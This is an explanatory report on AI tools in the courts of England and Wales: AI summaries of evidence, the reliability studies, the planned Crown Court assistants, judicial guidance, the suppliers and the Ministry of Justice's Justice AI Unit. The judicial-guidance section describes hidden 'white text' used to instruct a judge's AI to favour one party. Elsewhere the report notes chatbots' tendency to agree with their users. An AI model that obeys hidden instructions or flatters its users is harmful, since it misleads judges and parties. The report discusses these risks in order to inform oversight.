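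A judge can quickly reject an unnecessary redaction but has to read the whole document to find a detail the tool missed. Missing a detail is usually worse, because a name can't be made secret again once people have read it. But a judgment without its important facts may no longer explain the decision, so a fair test would count both missed details and unnecessary redactions. The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review found seven AI tools in use, on trial or under consideration at HMCTS, including one for anonymisation. Only a project on searching documents in civil cases had a published evaluation.

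### Summaries of witness statements

Leveson suggested that courts could rely on AI summaries of witness statements when making case management decisions, according to Nation.Cymru's *Justice Secretary David Lammy to push for more use of AI* (2026). These decisions cover trial preparation, such as which witnesses must attend and what the prosecution still has to provide, but not whether the defendant is guilty.

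The Independent described the proposal slightly differently, as AI to help court officials review witness statements. Szaniszlo, in *Use AI to help tackle huge court backlog, says top retired judge*, reported a related recommendation that AI summarise the initial details of the prosecution case (the first papers the prosecution provides) to help court staff with early reviews. If staff use a summary to advise a judge, the judge may not know that the advice is based on it.

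Leveson said courts should use AI "solely to augment rather than replace human decision-making", and warned that it can be biased or invent facts. He also opposed "predictive" tools, which use data to forecast outcomes. He was probably thinking of predictions about people, such as whether someone will reoffend, because he supports AI for listing. Taken literally, though, his objection would also rule out J-AI's estimates of how long trials will last.

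Even a routine case management decision can affect the verdict. Suppose one of the passers-by in the pub case mentions, near the end of a long statement, that a stranger was filming the fight. An AI summary is accurate about who threw the punches but leaves out the stranger. The judge sets a trial date without asking whether the police have looked for the video. By the time a lawyer notices the omission, the stranger may have deleted the video.

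The Judiciary of England and Wales reported that judges and criminal justice agencies had agreed that using AI requires transparency and strict rules on confidentiality and data. The judges' July response to Leveson did not address summaries of witness statements.

Errors could also build up as a case moves through the system. Leveson supports using AI to help police draft witness statements and prosecutors summarise case files. If the court then summarised the file again, its version would be three steps away from what the witness said. If each step kept 95 per cent of the important facts it received, only about 86 per cent would survive all three.

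If nobody catches a fact that AI has invented, it can be used to justify an official decision. In January 2026 a review found that police had relied partly on a false claim from Microsoft's Copilot to justify banning Maccabi Tel Aviv fans from a match at Aston Villa. A police report mentioned an earlier game between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place.

### How reliable are summaries and legal research?

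The closest British evidence on summarising case papers comes from a Home Office pilot in which officials who decide asylum claims used AI summaries of interview transcripts. The Nuffield Foundation reports that these officials reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average than a comparison group, a saving of 32 per cent. That implies they took about 49 minutes rather than 72. The officials reported the times themselves.

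Specialists checked every summary before the officials saw it and removed 9 per cent as inaccurate or incomplete. A later check of a sample of decisions found similar quality with and without the tool. This is encouraging, but the specialists had already removed the worst summaries. A court would need equally good checks to expect the same result, and any check that took more than 23 minutes would wipe out the time saved.

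Police in Hertfordshire had less success using AI to draft witness statements. The drafts sometimes contained invented material and did not tell a coherent story, and correcting them took up any time officers had saved. PROBabLE Futures' *Consultation Response to Sir Brian Levesons Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2025), from a university research project on AI in law enforcement, warned that courts could face the same problem. It accepted that AI could speed up cases by helping prosecution and defence lawyers with documents, but raised concerns about whether courts would have the skills and resources to check the AI's output.

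Legal research adds another kind of error, because the software has to find the right law as well as describe it. In a 2025 study, Magesh and colleagues put 202 questions about American law to three commercial research tools. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each gave false or misleading answers to 17 per cent of them, and Westlaw's AI tool to 33 per cent. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, disputed the findings and said its tool was about 90 per cent accurate. Some questions contained false assumptions, so the error rate in everyday work may have been lower.

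Many of the mistakes were hard to spot. The tools sometimes presented one side's argument as the court's ruling or cited a real case that a later court had overruled. Checking that a case exists would not catch either mistake.

In a 2025 test on insolvency law in England and Wales, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 21 per cent on its own and 47 per cent when researchers gave it a library of relevant legal material. The best version, using the later GPT-4o, reached 55 per cent. It was still poor at finding cases. Only 24 per cent of those it picked were correct, and it found a third of the ones it should have.

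These studies, published in 2025, tested models much weaker than today's, so their percentages don't reliably show how often a new court assistant would make mistakes. The studies are more useful for showing what to test, including whether a tool can distinguish arguments from rulings and identify cases that are no longer good law.

In 2026 people were still submitting AI work without checking it. In January a tax tribunal found that AI had produced summaries of five cases for a taxpayer's representatives. According to the law firm CMS, the summaries were wrong or misleading and the cases were irrelevant. Another law firm, Slaughter and May, described an immigration adviser who unknowingly used fictitious cases from Google's AI Mode. The Upper Tribunal, which dealt with that matter, still called AI tools "a step forward in legal practice" when people use them properly.

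Such cases show how unchecked work can slow a court down. *AI at the tax tribunal*, published by the Scottish accountancy body ICAS, reports a tribunal's explanation that when it finds a flaw in an AI-written document, it treats the rest with great caution and takes longer to check every relevant point. The cases do not give an error rate, because nobody counts the accurate AI summaries that pass without comment.

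### The planned Crown Court assistants

On 9 June 2026, Lammy announced plans for AI "legal assistants" to help with research and case analysis in the Crown Court. The Ministry of Justice said it would develop them with legal experts and AI companies. Officials compared them to "digital paralegals" that would summarise documents, find earlier cases and manage files, according to Scottish Legal News' *Judges to test AI assistants in bid to speed up Crown Court*. Ministers believed the assistants could save thousands of hours of preparation.

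The ministry's press release referred to legal professionals and staff using the AI tools, while Scottish Legal News reported that judges would get them too. An AI assistant for a barrister could look for weaknesses in the other side's case, but one for a judge should present both sides fairly. Developers would need to test the two uses separately, even if both relied on the same model.

The ministry promised to try the assistants first in "highly controlled environments" with clear standards for safe and ethical use. Only software that met the standards of judges and lawyers would be considered for use in court. The announcement did not name any developers, set a date for trials in a working court or specify how accurate the assistants must be. A day later, New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) described the technology as "yet to be developed".

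That same week the government announced its AI Growth Labs, where companies can develop AI products in a controlled setting before selling them. Legal Futures reported that the legal sector will be the first to take part. The labs could help companies make tools for solicitors and barristers as well as for courts. The ministry did not say whether it would use the labs to test its own Crown Court assistants.

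Andrew Thomas, vice-chairman of the Criminal Bar Association, accepted that AI could help judges and lawyers but wanted clear guidance and checks, because "the devil is always in the details". Leveson recommended evaluating the main reforms from the start against a clear baseline. For the assistants, that would mean measuring how long preparation takes now and how often people miss something important without AI. Without those earlier measurements, the ministry will struggle to show whether the assistants have improved anything.

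### A judge who used AI

Christopher McNall was the first judge in England and Wales to confirm using Copilot in a reported decision, according to the Nuffield Foundation. His decision in *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), in the First-tier Tribunal (Tax Chamber), concerned eleven tax appeals with about £15 million at stake. The taxpayers wanted HMRC, the tax authority, to hand over five categories of documents. McNall ordered a further search for two categories, allowed a narrower version of two more and refused the fifth.

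McNall used AI mainly to summarise the papers. He treated the summaries as a first draft, satisfied himself that they were accurate and did not use AI for legal research. He thought the case suited this approach because both sides had put their arguments in writing, there was no hearing, and he did not have to decide whether anyone was telling the truth. He wrote that weighing the arguments and framing the order had been "entirely mine".

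McNall used AI carefully, but this was an easy example. The parties' arguments were in five documents, plus enclosures, so he could realistically compare the summaries with the originals. He did not say how much time AI saved or whether he had to correct anything. Summaries save the most time in cases with far more material, but they are also hardest to check there. Lammy pointed out that a single criminal case can involve tens of thousands of messages. If 20,000 messages averaged 15 words each, reading them all at 200 words a minute would take 25 hours.

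### Does a summary shape the decision?

As with J-AI, the Ministry of Justice and HMCTS promise that judges will still make the decisions. But a summary affects which facts the judge notices. In the pub example, the judge makes every decision but never asks about the video.

Drafting tools can also reinforce a judge's first view of a case. Researchers in Shenzhen, China, studied courts where the judge reaches an initial view, AI drafts reasons for it and the judge revises them. They warned of "echoes of bias", because the software may select points that support the initial view. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes discover that the argument does not work. The Shenzhen courts are very different from English ones, but this risk does not depend much on the legal system.

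In a 2025 study, 12 UK judges were open to using AI for research and summaries but worried that relying on it could weaken judges' analytical skills, particularly in the lower courts. The group was small and its members had volunteered, so their views may not be typical.

Supporters can reply that judges already depend on other people's summaries. Barristers summarise their cases, and clerks and judicial assistants help some judges prepare. A tired judge skimming 300 pages can also miss an important detail. This is a good reason to compare AI with how judges work now rather than with a perfect reading of every page.

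But the other side can read a barrister's summary and object to it, which they can't do with a judge's private AI summary. Courts could fix this by giving the AI summary to both sides, with links to the original passages. The defence lawyer in the pub case might then notice that the video was missing. Checking the summary would take the lawyers some time, but they should already know the papers well.

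Another reply is that judges give reasons and parties can appeal. This protects parties better when there is a full judgment than when a judge makes a case management decision, which may have only brief reasons. It also helps only if someone notices the error. McNall chose to explain how he had used AI, although judges do not generally have to say how they prepared. Otherwise, the parties might not have known there was an AI summary to question.

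Lawyers may trust AI less than critics fear. In a Czech experiment, 75 lawyers and law students scored two documents written by people, one of which was presented as AI's work. They gave the supposed AI document an average of 4.21 out of 5 for correctness and the other 4.69. But they had been asked to assess the documents, and a judge with a full list of cases may read less critically.

There is little direct evidence on whether judges would notice a bad AI summary. The Nuffield Foundation found no evaluation of AI in use in UK justice that examined whether human oversight works. Researchers could test whether judges notice by giving them the same case papers, adding to some sets an AI summary that omits one important fact, and comparing their decisions.

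## Who controls and supplies the AI that judges use?

The government pays for the AI that judges use, and it is often a party to the cases they decide. Asylum seekers appeal against Home Office decisions, taxpayers appeal against HMRC decisions, and prisoners may sue the Ministry of Justice over their conditions. The state also brings most criminal prosecutions, through the Crown Prosecution Service.

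Under the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, ministers must uphold the independence of judges and must not use special access to them to influence particular decisions. Deliberate interference through software would break that rule, and there is no sign of it. Unintended influence is harder to prevent. Suppose a prisoner sues the Ministry of Justice over an unheated cell, and the judge summarises 400 pages of papers with a tool that the ministry built and set to keep summaries short. The prisoner reported the cold on 30 separate days, but the summary mentions only "several complaints". The ministry's design choice has made the prisoner's case look weaker, even though no official interfered.

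The state has always supplied judges with courtrooms, staff and computers, and judges still rule against it. English courts test for apparent bias by asking whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the judge was biased. Using a government laptop wouldn't fail that test, and using most AI tools probably wouldn't either. But unlike a laptop, an AI tool can affect which facts a judge sees first.

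A judge might ask an AI tool to look for weaknesses in a draft ruling against the ministry. Anyone who can read that conversation can tell the likely result, so ministry officials should have no access to it.

### The tools and their suppliers

New Law Journal quotes Sir Colin Birss, the lead judge for AI, as saying that judges have two secure AI systems. One is a version of Microsoft's Copilot that every judge can use. HMCTS and the ministry developed the other, which is apparently the transcription tool. Other tools are still being tested or only planned.

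| Tool | Supplier | Users |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot, basic version | Microsoft | All judges |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | Microsoft | Senior judges with leadership roles |
| Judicial Transcribe | The ministry and HMCTS | Immigration and asylum judges |
| J-AI | Not announced | Judges and listing officers in the two pilot courts |
| Crown Court "legal assistants" | The ministry, with legal experts and AI companies | Planned for courts and lawyers |

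Microsoft 365 Copilot can search a user's own emails, documents and calendar, so it can see more of a judge's work than a chatbot that sees only what the judge gives it. The Judicial Office bought 300 licences in July 2025 for "leadership judges", including the Lady Chief Justice and the Master of the Rolls, according to *Courts*, a written answer to an MP (Sackman, 2025). The Judicial Office supports judges but is part of the Ministry of Justice, so judges depend on the ministry even for tools that their own support staff buy.

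The ministry's civil servants also use Copilot. The Nuffield Foundation's *Artificial intelligence and justice* notes that Lammy, in his February speech at a Microsoft event, described the ministry as one of the fastest-growing users of Copilot in government. A shared product is cheaper to support and makes training easier, but a price rise or faulty update from Microsoft could affect judges, court staff and ministry officials at the same time.

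Some judges use AI outside the official systems. The Nuffield Foundation's policy brief on civil justice, published in July 2026, reports growing informal use of general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT and Claude by lawyers, judges and people without lawyers. HMCTS cannot control the settings of a chatbot that a judge uses privately, or easily find out what the judge has typed into it. Supplying a good official tool is probably the best way to discourage private use.

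### The judges' own rules

Ministers leave the rules on using AI to the judges. When a peer asked what safeguards protected judicial independence, accuracy and transparency, the justice minister Baroness Levitt pointed to the judiciary's own policies (Levitt (2025), in *Courts*). This respects the separation between ministers and judges, but makes it harder for Parliament to hold anyone responsible, because judges do not answer to MPs for how they use the tools in a case, although ministers do answer for what the tools cost.

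The main rules are in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (October 2025). It is the third version since December 2023, and the second, from April 2025, had a separate section on Copilot. The guidance applies to all judicial office holders, including magistrates.

Judges can use AI to summarise long documents and for administrative work, but judicial guidance advises against using it for legal research or analysis, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and the Judiciary*. They must protect confidential information, watch for bias and understand what a tool can and can't do. UK Human Rights Blog's *The Latest Judicial Guidance on AI* (2025) explains that the October version also covers "white text", which is text made the same colour as the page so that people can't see it but an AI tool can read it. A dishonest party could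 use it to instruct the judge's software to describe that party's case as the stronger one, so the parties to a case, as well as ministers and suppliers, might influence a summary.

On 9 October 2026 Birss added the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It guides senior judges in their work with HMCTS and the ministry, and gives judges more say over which tools they get. Scottish Legal News reported that a steering group under the lead AI judge must assess the legal, ethical, security and other risks of any new product or use before it goes ahead. Judges should therefore be able to block a tool they distrust, although they would still need the ministry's money to replace it. The statement covers tools used "by or on behalf of the judiciary". Listing officers schedule cases on judges' behalf, so J-AI ought to go through the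 steering group.

Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to a business standard and have no web access, according to *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* (Rose, 2026). Turning off web access reduces the risk of leaks but also stops a tool from looking up recent law. Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, American authorities with a valid legal order can require a US company to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in the UK.

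The statement prohibits using AI to determine the outcome of a case or to displace the judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or discretion. But the judiciary has also tested AI for analysing documents and building chronologies, and these tasks can involve assessing evidence. In the pub case, suppose one passer-by says the defendant threw the first punch and the other says the victim did. An AI chronology that reads "22:40, defendant punches victim" presents the first account as fact. The chronology would leave that assessment to the judge if it gave both accounts, with links to the statements.

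Judges must also review, verify and approve every AI output they use. This is easy for a short email, but "verifying" a summary of 400 pages could mean reading all 400, which would remove most of the summary's benefit, or checking a few important passages.

### What the criminal justice agencies agreed

Judges control only part of what happens to a criminal case. Police and prosecutors prepare the papers before a judge sees them, and they use AI of their own. The Senior Presiding Judge chairs the Criminal Courts Improvement Group, which brings these organisations together. In July 2026 the Judiciary of England and Wales reported that the group's members had shared information on their current and planned use of AI and collected details of their existing rules. They had also agreed that AI needs strong guardrails, transparency requirements and strict handling of confidential data, and that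 it must assist human decisions and not replace them.

The agencies agree that rules are necessary, but the published account doesn't set out the rules, who would enforce them, or what would happen to an agency that broke them. "Transparency" could mean telling the defendant that AI summarised the evidence, telling the public which tools exist, or only telling the other agencies. The difference matters because errors can build up between agencies. For example, a judge could check a court summary perfectly and still never learn of a remark that police software left out.

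The group is also helping to develop and test new AI tools to improve productivity. That gives it practical knowledge of what can go wrong, but also a reason to want the tools to succeed. HMCTS made an equally general promise in *Using artificial intelligence to improve justice services* (2026) to use AI only where it is "appropriate, safe and properly controlled".

### Do the parties find out?

Parties usually don't know whether a judge has used AI unless the judge volunteers the information, as the tax judge Christopher McNall did. In their reports on the October statement, neither Rose nor Scottish Legal News mentions any duty to tell the parties.

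In October 2026 the Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts, recommended that people declare the use of AI in preparing witness statements and expert reports, according to Legal Futures' *Witnesses of fact and experts "should have to declare AI use"* (2026). Even if the courts adopt this, a judge would not have to declare using AI to summarise those statements.

One reason to treat a witness statement differently from a judge's preparation is that only the statement is evidence. It should be the witness's own account, so the court needs to know if software supplied the words. The parties can also appeal against the reasons a judge gives after preparing.

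Requiring judges to list every use of AI could also cause pointless disputes, with the losing side demanding to see each prompt. A narrower rule would avoid most of these disputes. Each court could publish which AI tools its judges may use and for which tasks, and judges would have to share only their AI summaries of contested evidence.

### What senior judges think of AI

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who was head of civil justice as Master of the Rolls, has been the most enthusiastic of the senior judges about AI. In May 2026 he predicted that lawyers and judges would come to use AI in everything they do, and that this would make justice quicker and its cost more proportionate (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026)). His prediction goes well beyond the judges' guidance, which doesn't recommend AI for legal research or analysis, a large part of a judge's work. The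 guidance may change again as the tools improve.

Birss, who was due to succeed Vos in November 2026, is more guarded. He sees "potentially transformative implications for justice" but describes the judiciary's approach as "cautious but positive". His interest is partly in people who can't afford lawyers. Rose reported that he acknowledged AI's role in opening up access to justice, despite the problems it brings, and that he wants civil justice to remain accessible to individuals and small businesses.

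The Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, matters more to Lammy's plan because she leads the judiciary on criminal justice. She and the Senior President of Tribunals issued the first AI guidance in 2023. Her foreword to the judges' July 2026 response to Leveson listed co-ordinating "the responsible use of artificial intelligence" among areas of significant progress, but gave AI no special prominence. She put more weight on money, calling it vital that efficiency reforms have enough long-term funding, including for buildings and equipment. Lammy also promised more money, so they do not openly disagree, but her foreword does not support the idea that AI could make up for a lack of funding.

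### Buying tools or building them

An in-house tool gives the courts more control than Copilot, because government developers can adapt it to courtroom language, inspect how it works and keep it unchanged while researchers test it. Microsoft decides when to change the model underlying Copilot. A court that finds the summaries reliable in March may be using a different model by September, and would need to repeat its tests to know whether they were still reliable.

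Building tools in-house has a constitutional disadvantage, though, because the ministry is a party to some cases and other government departments are parties to many more. Microsoft appears in court far less often, so a judge deciding a prisoner's claim against the ministry might reasonably prefer Microsoft's software to the ministry's. In-house tools also need a permanent team of skilled developers, which the ministry is trying to build up through its Justice AI Unit. The ministry may still depend on companies even then, because a government team can write its own software around a language model that it rents.

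Whichever it chooses, the ministry could reduce the risks through its contracts and system design. It could require suppliers to give notice before changing a model, keep records in a form that other products can read, and store judges' prompts where neither officials nor the supplier can read them without a judge's permission. In November 2025 Sackman told an MP that the judges' version of Copilot had been through a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks to personal information. This is necessary, but it doesn't test whether the summaries are accurate.

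### "Delegated by default"

Natalie Byrom, who used to advise HMCTS on technology, has made the fullest criticism of the government's reliance on companies. Her report for the Nuffield Family Justice Observatory, *Delegated by default?*, covers the family courts, which deal with divorce and the care of children. *Family law AI tools “could make conflict worse”* (Hilborne, 2026) set out the report's main findings in November.

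Byrom argues that the government once deliberately chose technology that the public sector built and owned, but now increasingly leaves digital and AI services to private providers. She says this change was unplanned and resulted from tight budgets, the rapid arrival of generative AI and the poor performance of HMCTS's £1 billion programme to digitise the courts. Regulation has not kept up, leaving protections that she calls "wholly inadequate".

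Much of Byrom's evidence is about services that people use before they reach a judge. She looked at eight companies that LawtechUK's industry tracker lists as offering family law services. Only three could plausibly help to resolve a dispute, and no legal services regulator covered them. The Competition and Markets Authority had already opened an investigation into one company over concerns that it was misleading consumers. People who take legal advice from ChatGPT have no redress if it is wrong. Byrom also warns that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which could make separating couples less willing to compromise and help abusive former partners to flood the courts with plausible documents.

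If she is right about the documents, AI could add to judges' work while also helping them get through it. The risk is greater in the family courts, where many people represent themselves, than in the Crown Court, where prosecutors decide which cases to bring.

Her criticism of judges' own use of Copilot applies more directly to Lammy's plan. She writes that the permitted uses have emerged "piecemeal" through guidance, policy documents and speeches instead of a published process. She also points out that Microsoft advises against using Copilot "in ways that could affect an individual's legal status or rights", and almost everything a judge decides affects one or the other.

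Judges could reply that Copilot only helps them prepare and that they make the decision themselves. That is a good answer for emails and meeting notes but a weaker one for summaries of evidence, which can shape the decision. If Microsoft's advice covers such uses, the company could also cite it when something goes wrong, leaving the judge and the ministry to take the blame. The October statement, issued shortly before news of Byrom's report appeared, addresses part of her complaint by setting up a formal process for approving tools. The steering group would address more of it by publishing its decisions.

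Byrom's general argument is less convincing as a case for building everything in-house. The £1 billion programme that she says underperformed was the public sector's own project, and the ministry still builds tools such as Judicial Transcribe. ExChange Wales' *Delegated By Default?* summarises her recommendations, which concentrate on better governance, transparency and consumer protection and would be useful whoever wrote the software.

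### Ministers' case for moving quickly

Sackman had made the opposing case in September, before Byrom's report came out. She told a conference of City of London lawyers that the government could not allow a "two-tier system" in which the top law firms use the latest AI while their cases go to courts "stuck in the analogue age" (Rose, 2026, *Courts cannot be left behind in AI rush, says minister*). She called the ministry "a leader of the pack" in government for adopting AI, citing transcription and case summaries for judges as examples.

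If AI lets a large firm search a million documents and file longer arguments, a judge working by hand will struggle to test those arguments, and a poorer opponent may struggle even more. Good tools for judges could help correct this imbalance.

But a law firm is a poor model for how courts should introduce AI. Clients can choose their firm, ask what software it uses and leave if they dislike the answer, while people in court can't choose their judge. A court also has to be fair to both sides, whereas a firm works for only one. Courts can therefore justify moving more slowly than firms, especially in using AI to summarise evidence. They have much less reason to wait before using it to schedule meetings or draft routine letters.

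### What has the government published?

The Law Society supports modernisation, but Nation.Cymru reported that the society had "reservations" about AI in the courts when Lammy announced his plan. In June the society asked for published evaluations of AI in the Crown Court, a modest request that the government has so far done little to meet. Ministers have not promised to publish the J-AI pilot's results, and most of the AI tools that the Nuffield Foundation's review found at HMCTS had no published evaluation.

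Public bodies can also use the Algorithmic Transparency Reporting Standard, a template for describing what an AI tool does, what data it uses and how people oversee it. In *Family Proceedings*, a Ministry of Justice answer to a parliamentary question, a minister said that all the department's AI followed this standard. Yet Judicial Transcribe came into use without a finished record. Publishing these records promptly would let outsiders see who supplies each tool and ask better questions, without requiring any judge to discuss a particular case.

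However, a transparency record only describes a tool and can't show whether it works. For that, the public needs numerical test results, because a press release that calls a pilot "successful" leaves out how uncertain the result is. Suppose a pilot checks 200 AI summaries and finds that four omit something important. The measured error rate is 2 per cent, but with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent. A court using 10,000 summaries a year might then have between 50 and 500 serious omissions.

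Holli Sargeant, who wrote the Nuffield Foundation's review, found plenty of evidence on efficiency and how well tools perform tasks, but very little on whether AI helps people to get justice (Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice “not being measured”*). Measuring this for judges' tools would mean checking whether decisions change, whether more are appealed and whether people without lawyers do worse, which could take years. Some simpler evidence should already exist, because the judiciary ran pilots to test how reliable the tools were and how much checking they needed. Judges used what they learned to write the October statement but do not appear to have published the results.

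## What are the Justice AI Unit, academy and fellowship?

The Justice AI Unit is the Ministry of Justice's team for building AI tools and helping staff use them. It serves prisons and the probation service as well as the courts. The academy is a six-month paid internship in the unit, and the fellowship brings in more senior specialists. In February 2026 Lammy spoke of "launching" both, but the ministry had started them in 2025.

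### How the unit began

The ministry created the unit in late 2024. In January 2025 the minister Nicholas Dakin told Parliament that the unit would write an AI strategy for the department and its agencies, according to Parallel Parliament's *Ministry of Justice* (2025). Civil Service World's *AI for all* reported that the unit's director, Dan James, is also the ministry's chief AI officer.

James had come into government through the No. 10 Innovation Fellowship, a scheme for outside specialists, and had studied whether sewage samples could help predict demand for hospital beds. In *Welcome to the Justice AI Unit blog* (June 2025), he credited that project's success to scientists, engineers and policymakers working directly with the people who would use the results. He wanted the unit to work the same way.

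ZenML's *Forward-Deployed AI Engineering in UK Government Justice System* (2026), a software company's summary of a talk by the unit's staff, gives a different reason for the unit's creation, tracing it to a crisis over prisoners released by mistake. Courts, prisons and probation used different identification numbers for the same person, and information got lost between them. But James's 2025 post doesn't mention releases, and Dakin talked about economic growth and better public services. Those accounts date from much nearer the unit's creation, so mistaken releases probably became a priority later.

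The same summary is the only public source for the unit's size. It says the unit grew from one person to about 40 in 18 months. It also includes a claim that a traditional government project would need 300 people to produce as much, but gives no basis for that figure.

### The AI Action Plan for Justice

On 31 July 2025 the Ministry of Justice published the strategy that Dakin had promised, the *AI action plan for justice* (2025). It runs for three years from April 2025, "subject to funding", and has three priorities: better foundations (such as data, computer systems and ethics rules), wider use of AI across the justice system, and investment in staff and outside partners. The unit co-ordinates the work, and a steering group of senior officials oversees the risks.

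Most of the plan deals with matters outside the courts, such as lessons for prisoners, predictions of violence in custody and a chatbot for separated parents. But J-AI probably originated in it. The ministry wrote that AI had helped the NHS schedule surgical teams, and that it would explore similar technology for prison places and court listing.

The ministry calls its method "Scan, Pilot, Scale". Officials look for promising tools, test a few and expand only those that prove worthwhile on measures chosen at the start of each project, such as accuracy, time saved and value for money. The method is sensible, but the ministry hasn't always shown publicly that it follows it. For example, Justice Transcribe was rolled out to every probation officer without a published error rate.

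The Law Society welcomed the plan, but its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, repeated a call for a free AI tool to help the public understand legal problems and find support, the Law Gazette reported. The tool would be similar to NHS 111's online service for health.

### Engineers in prisons, probation offices and courts

Lammy called the unit "forward-deployed to the frontline", borrowing a term from technology companies such as Palantir. A forward deployed engineer works beside the people who will use the software and learns what they need directly, rather than from someone else's written account.

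The first three Forward Deployed Engineers started in November 2025. James and Lhuillier, in *Announcing the first UK government Forward Deployed Engineers*, argued that an engineer builds better software after watching a probation officer use 15 systems to write one report. By 2026, according to ZenML, engineers were spending two or three days a week on site.

Suppose an engineer in a Crown Court office notices that staff copy interpreter bookings by hand from emails into the case system. The engineer builds a rough tool within days and switches it on for two members of staff, who send messages when it goes wrong. If it helps, more staff get it. If it doesn't, the engineer drops it. (The example is invented, but the steps are the unit's.)

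Working on site avoids a common failure in government technology, where a department spends years building what a contract specified and then finds that staff work differently. Official procedures often don't match what prison officers do, so an engineer who relied on them would build the wrong thing. Engineers on site also discover practical obstacles, such as Victorian prison walls too thick for Wi-Fi, which led them to write software that works offline and updates later.

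ZenML describes a team that trusts front-line staff to choose their own tools and wins over cautious committees by showing them a working product. That seems reasonable for interpreter bookings, but the approach is harder to apply to anything that might affect a judge's decision. Staff may find a tool that suggests which trial should go first convenient, but other people would suffer from its mistakes. Since October 2026 the judges' own steering group has had to assess new AI tools for the judiciary, which will slow the engineers down on the tools that most need caution.

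Depending on so few people is also risky. Two engineers built most of a probation product that went from first version to national use within a few months. If both left, the ministry would have nobody who fully understood it.

### What is the £12 million for?

Lammy said the unit's extra funding for 2026-27, over £12 million, would expand the ministry's AI capabilities and put the technology "into the hands of staff", but he gave no breakdown.

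Courts and tribunals will get £2.78 billion in the same year, so the £12 million for AI equals about 0.4 per cent of their settlement. Repairs and digital upgrades to court buildings will get £287 million, about 24 times as much as AI. These comparisons are only a guide to scale, because Lammy didn't say whether the AI money was part of the courts settlement, and some of it will go to prisons and probation. The share that could affect the Crown Court backlog may be quite small.

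A senior engineer at the unit, paid at the top of the London scale, costs about £110,000 a year including pension contributions. Even if all 40 staff cost that much, the bill would be £4.4 million a year. The extra £12 million would therefore either pay for a much larger team, or much of it will go on other things, such as software licences, computing and wider use of existing tools. Lammy's wording suggests the second. The £12 million is equivalent to about £126 for each of the ministry's 95,000 staff.

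The money also covers only one year. In its action plan, the ministry had asked for funding over several years, arguing that AI is "not a one-off investment" because someone has to monitor, retrain and improve the models. Lammy announced a multi-year settlement for the courts but gave no AI figure beyond 2026-27.

When an MP asked what it would cost to roll out the AI courts assistant, Sackman replied in March 2026 that the department had published no single estimate for AI across HMCTS, because costs depend on how courts use each tool. That is fair for tools still in testing, but without an estimate Parliament cannot judge whether £12 million is too much or too little.

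### Who can join the academy and fellowship?

An "academy" sounds like a place where court staff learn to use AI. The ministry does train its staff, but through separate schemes.

| Scheme | Who it is for | What they do | What is public about its progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice AI Academy | Students and recent graduates | Six-month paid internship in the unit | Recruiting in September 2025 and September 2026 |
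| Justice AI Fellowship | Senior AI and transformation specialists | Work in the unit | Launched by June 2025; at least one fellow by August |
| AI Talent Accelerator | The ministry's existing digital staff | Practical course in machine learning | Planned expansion in 2025 |
| General AI training | All staff, including leaders, lawyers and front-line workers | Learn the uses and risks of AI | Under way by June 2025 |

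The Ministry of Justice first advertised the academy in September 2025, five months before Lammy's speech. It offered four places in London at an annual salary of £40,014 to £42,859. Applicants needed a degree in AI, computer science, mathematics or a similar subject, and had to be able to program in Python. UK, Irish and Commonwealth citizens and some other nationals could apply.

Each intern gets a mentor, a learning plan and one project instead of a fixed syllabus. The project might involve automating emails, improving Justice Transcribe or exploring models that assess an offender's risk. The last option seems ambitious for a new graduate with six months, since a poor risk model could affect how long someone stays in prison.

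A year later, the Ministry of Justice advertised a single post, *Justice AI Academy Creative Intern*, to make videos, social media posts and web pages about the unit's work. Applications closed on 16 September 2026. The post suited a student of journalism, design or film and required no programming. Explaining AI to staff is useful, but it isn't what Lammy meant by bringing in "the best graduates and AI engineers".

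The academy had therefore opened well before December 2026, though on a tiny scale. The two adverts offered five places in total, and the ministry does not appear to have published how many people have joined. Six months' salary for the first four interns would cost at most about £86,000, less than 1 per cent of the new AI money.

Even less is public about the fellowship, which is modelled on the Downing Street scheme that James joined and aims to bring senior specialists into the ministry. The number of fellows, their pay and the length of their stay do not appear to be public. One fellow, Franzi Hasford, helped write the action plan using a secure version of ChatGPT, and a web link in the published plan contains a ChatGPT tracking tag. *What I learned from co-authoring the AI Action Plan for Justice* (Hasford, 2025) describes the experience as a careful balancing act. The unit's blog named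 the first three engineers, but none of the posts listed in the Justice AI Unit's *Building the Action Plan Explorer* announces a group of fellows or interns.

The ministry has another fellowship that is easily confused with this one. UKRI, the national research funding body, describes it in *MoJ AI evidence fellowship* (2026). That fellowship places a researcher with the ministry's policy analysts, not the Justice AI Unit, to develop AI that helps officials bring together research evidence.

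Microsoft doesn't seem to take part in either the academy or the Justice AI Fellowship, although Lammy mentioned a stronger relationship with the company in the same passage of his speech. The adverts name no outside partner, and the unit's own staff supervise the interns. Companies do help with staff training, and James named two British start-ups, Taught by Humans and Pair. The Government Digital Service works with the unit on the AI Talent Accelerator.

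General training probably matters more to the courts than five internships do. The ministry reported in the action plan that 36 per cent of its staff lacked confidence in using digital tools. If that holds across the workforce, about 34,000 people lack that confidence, and some of them will have to spot mistakes in AI transcripts or question a suggestion from J-AI.

### Do these placements work?

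Most of the evidence comes from people who took part. James says the sewage project produced a powerful and cheap way to track disease. Alex Casson, a biomedical engineer on another government fellowship, called that fellowship "a hands-on experience, not a spectator role" in Government Transformation's *Government seeks top tech talent to drive AI reform*. Casson learned how government uses scientific advice, which benefits a university researcher but doesn't show what the government gained.

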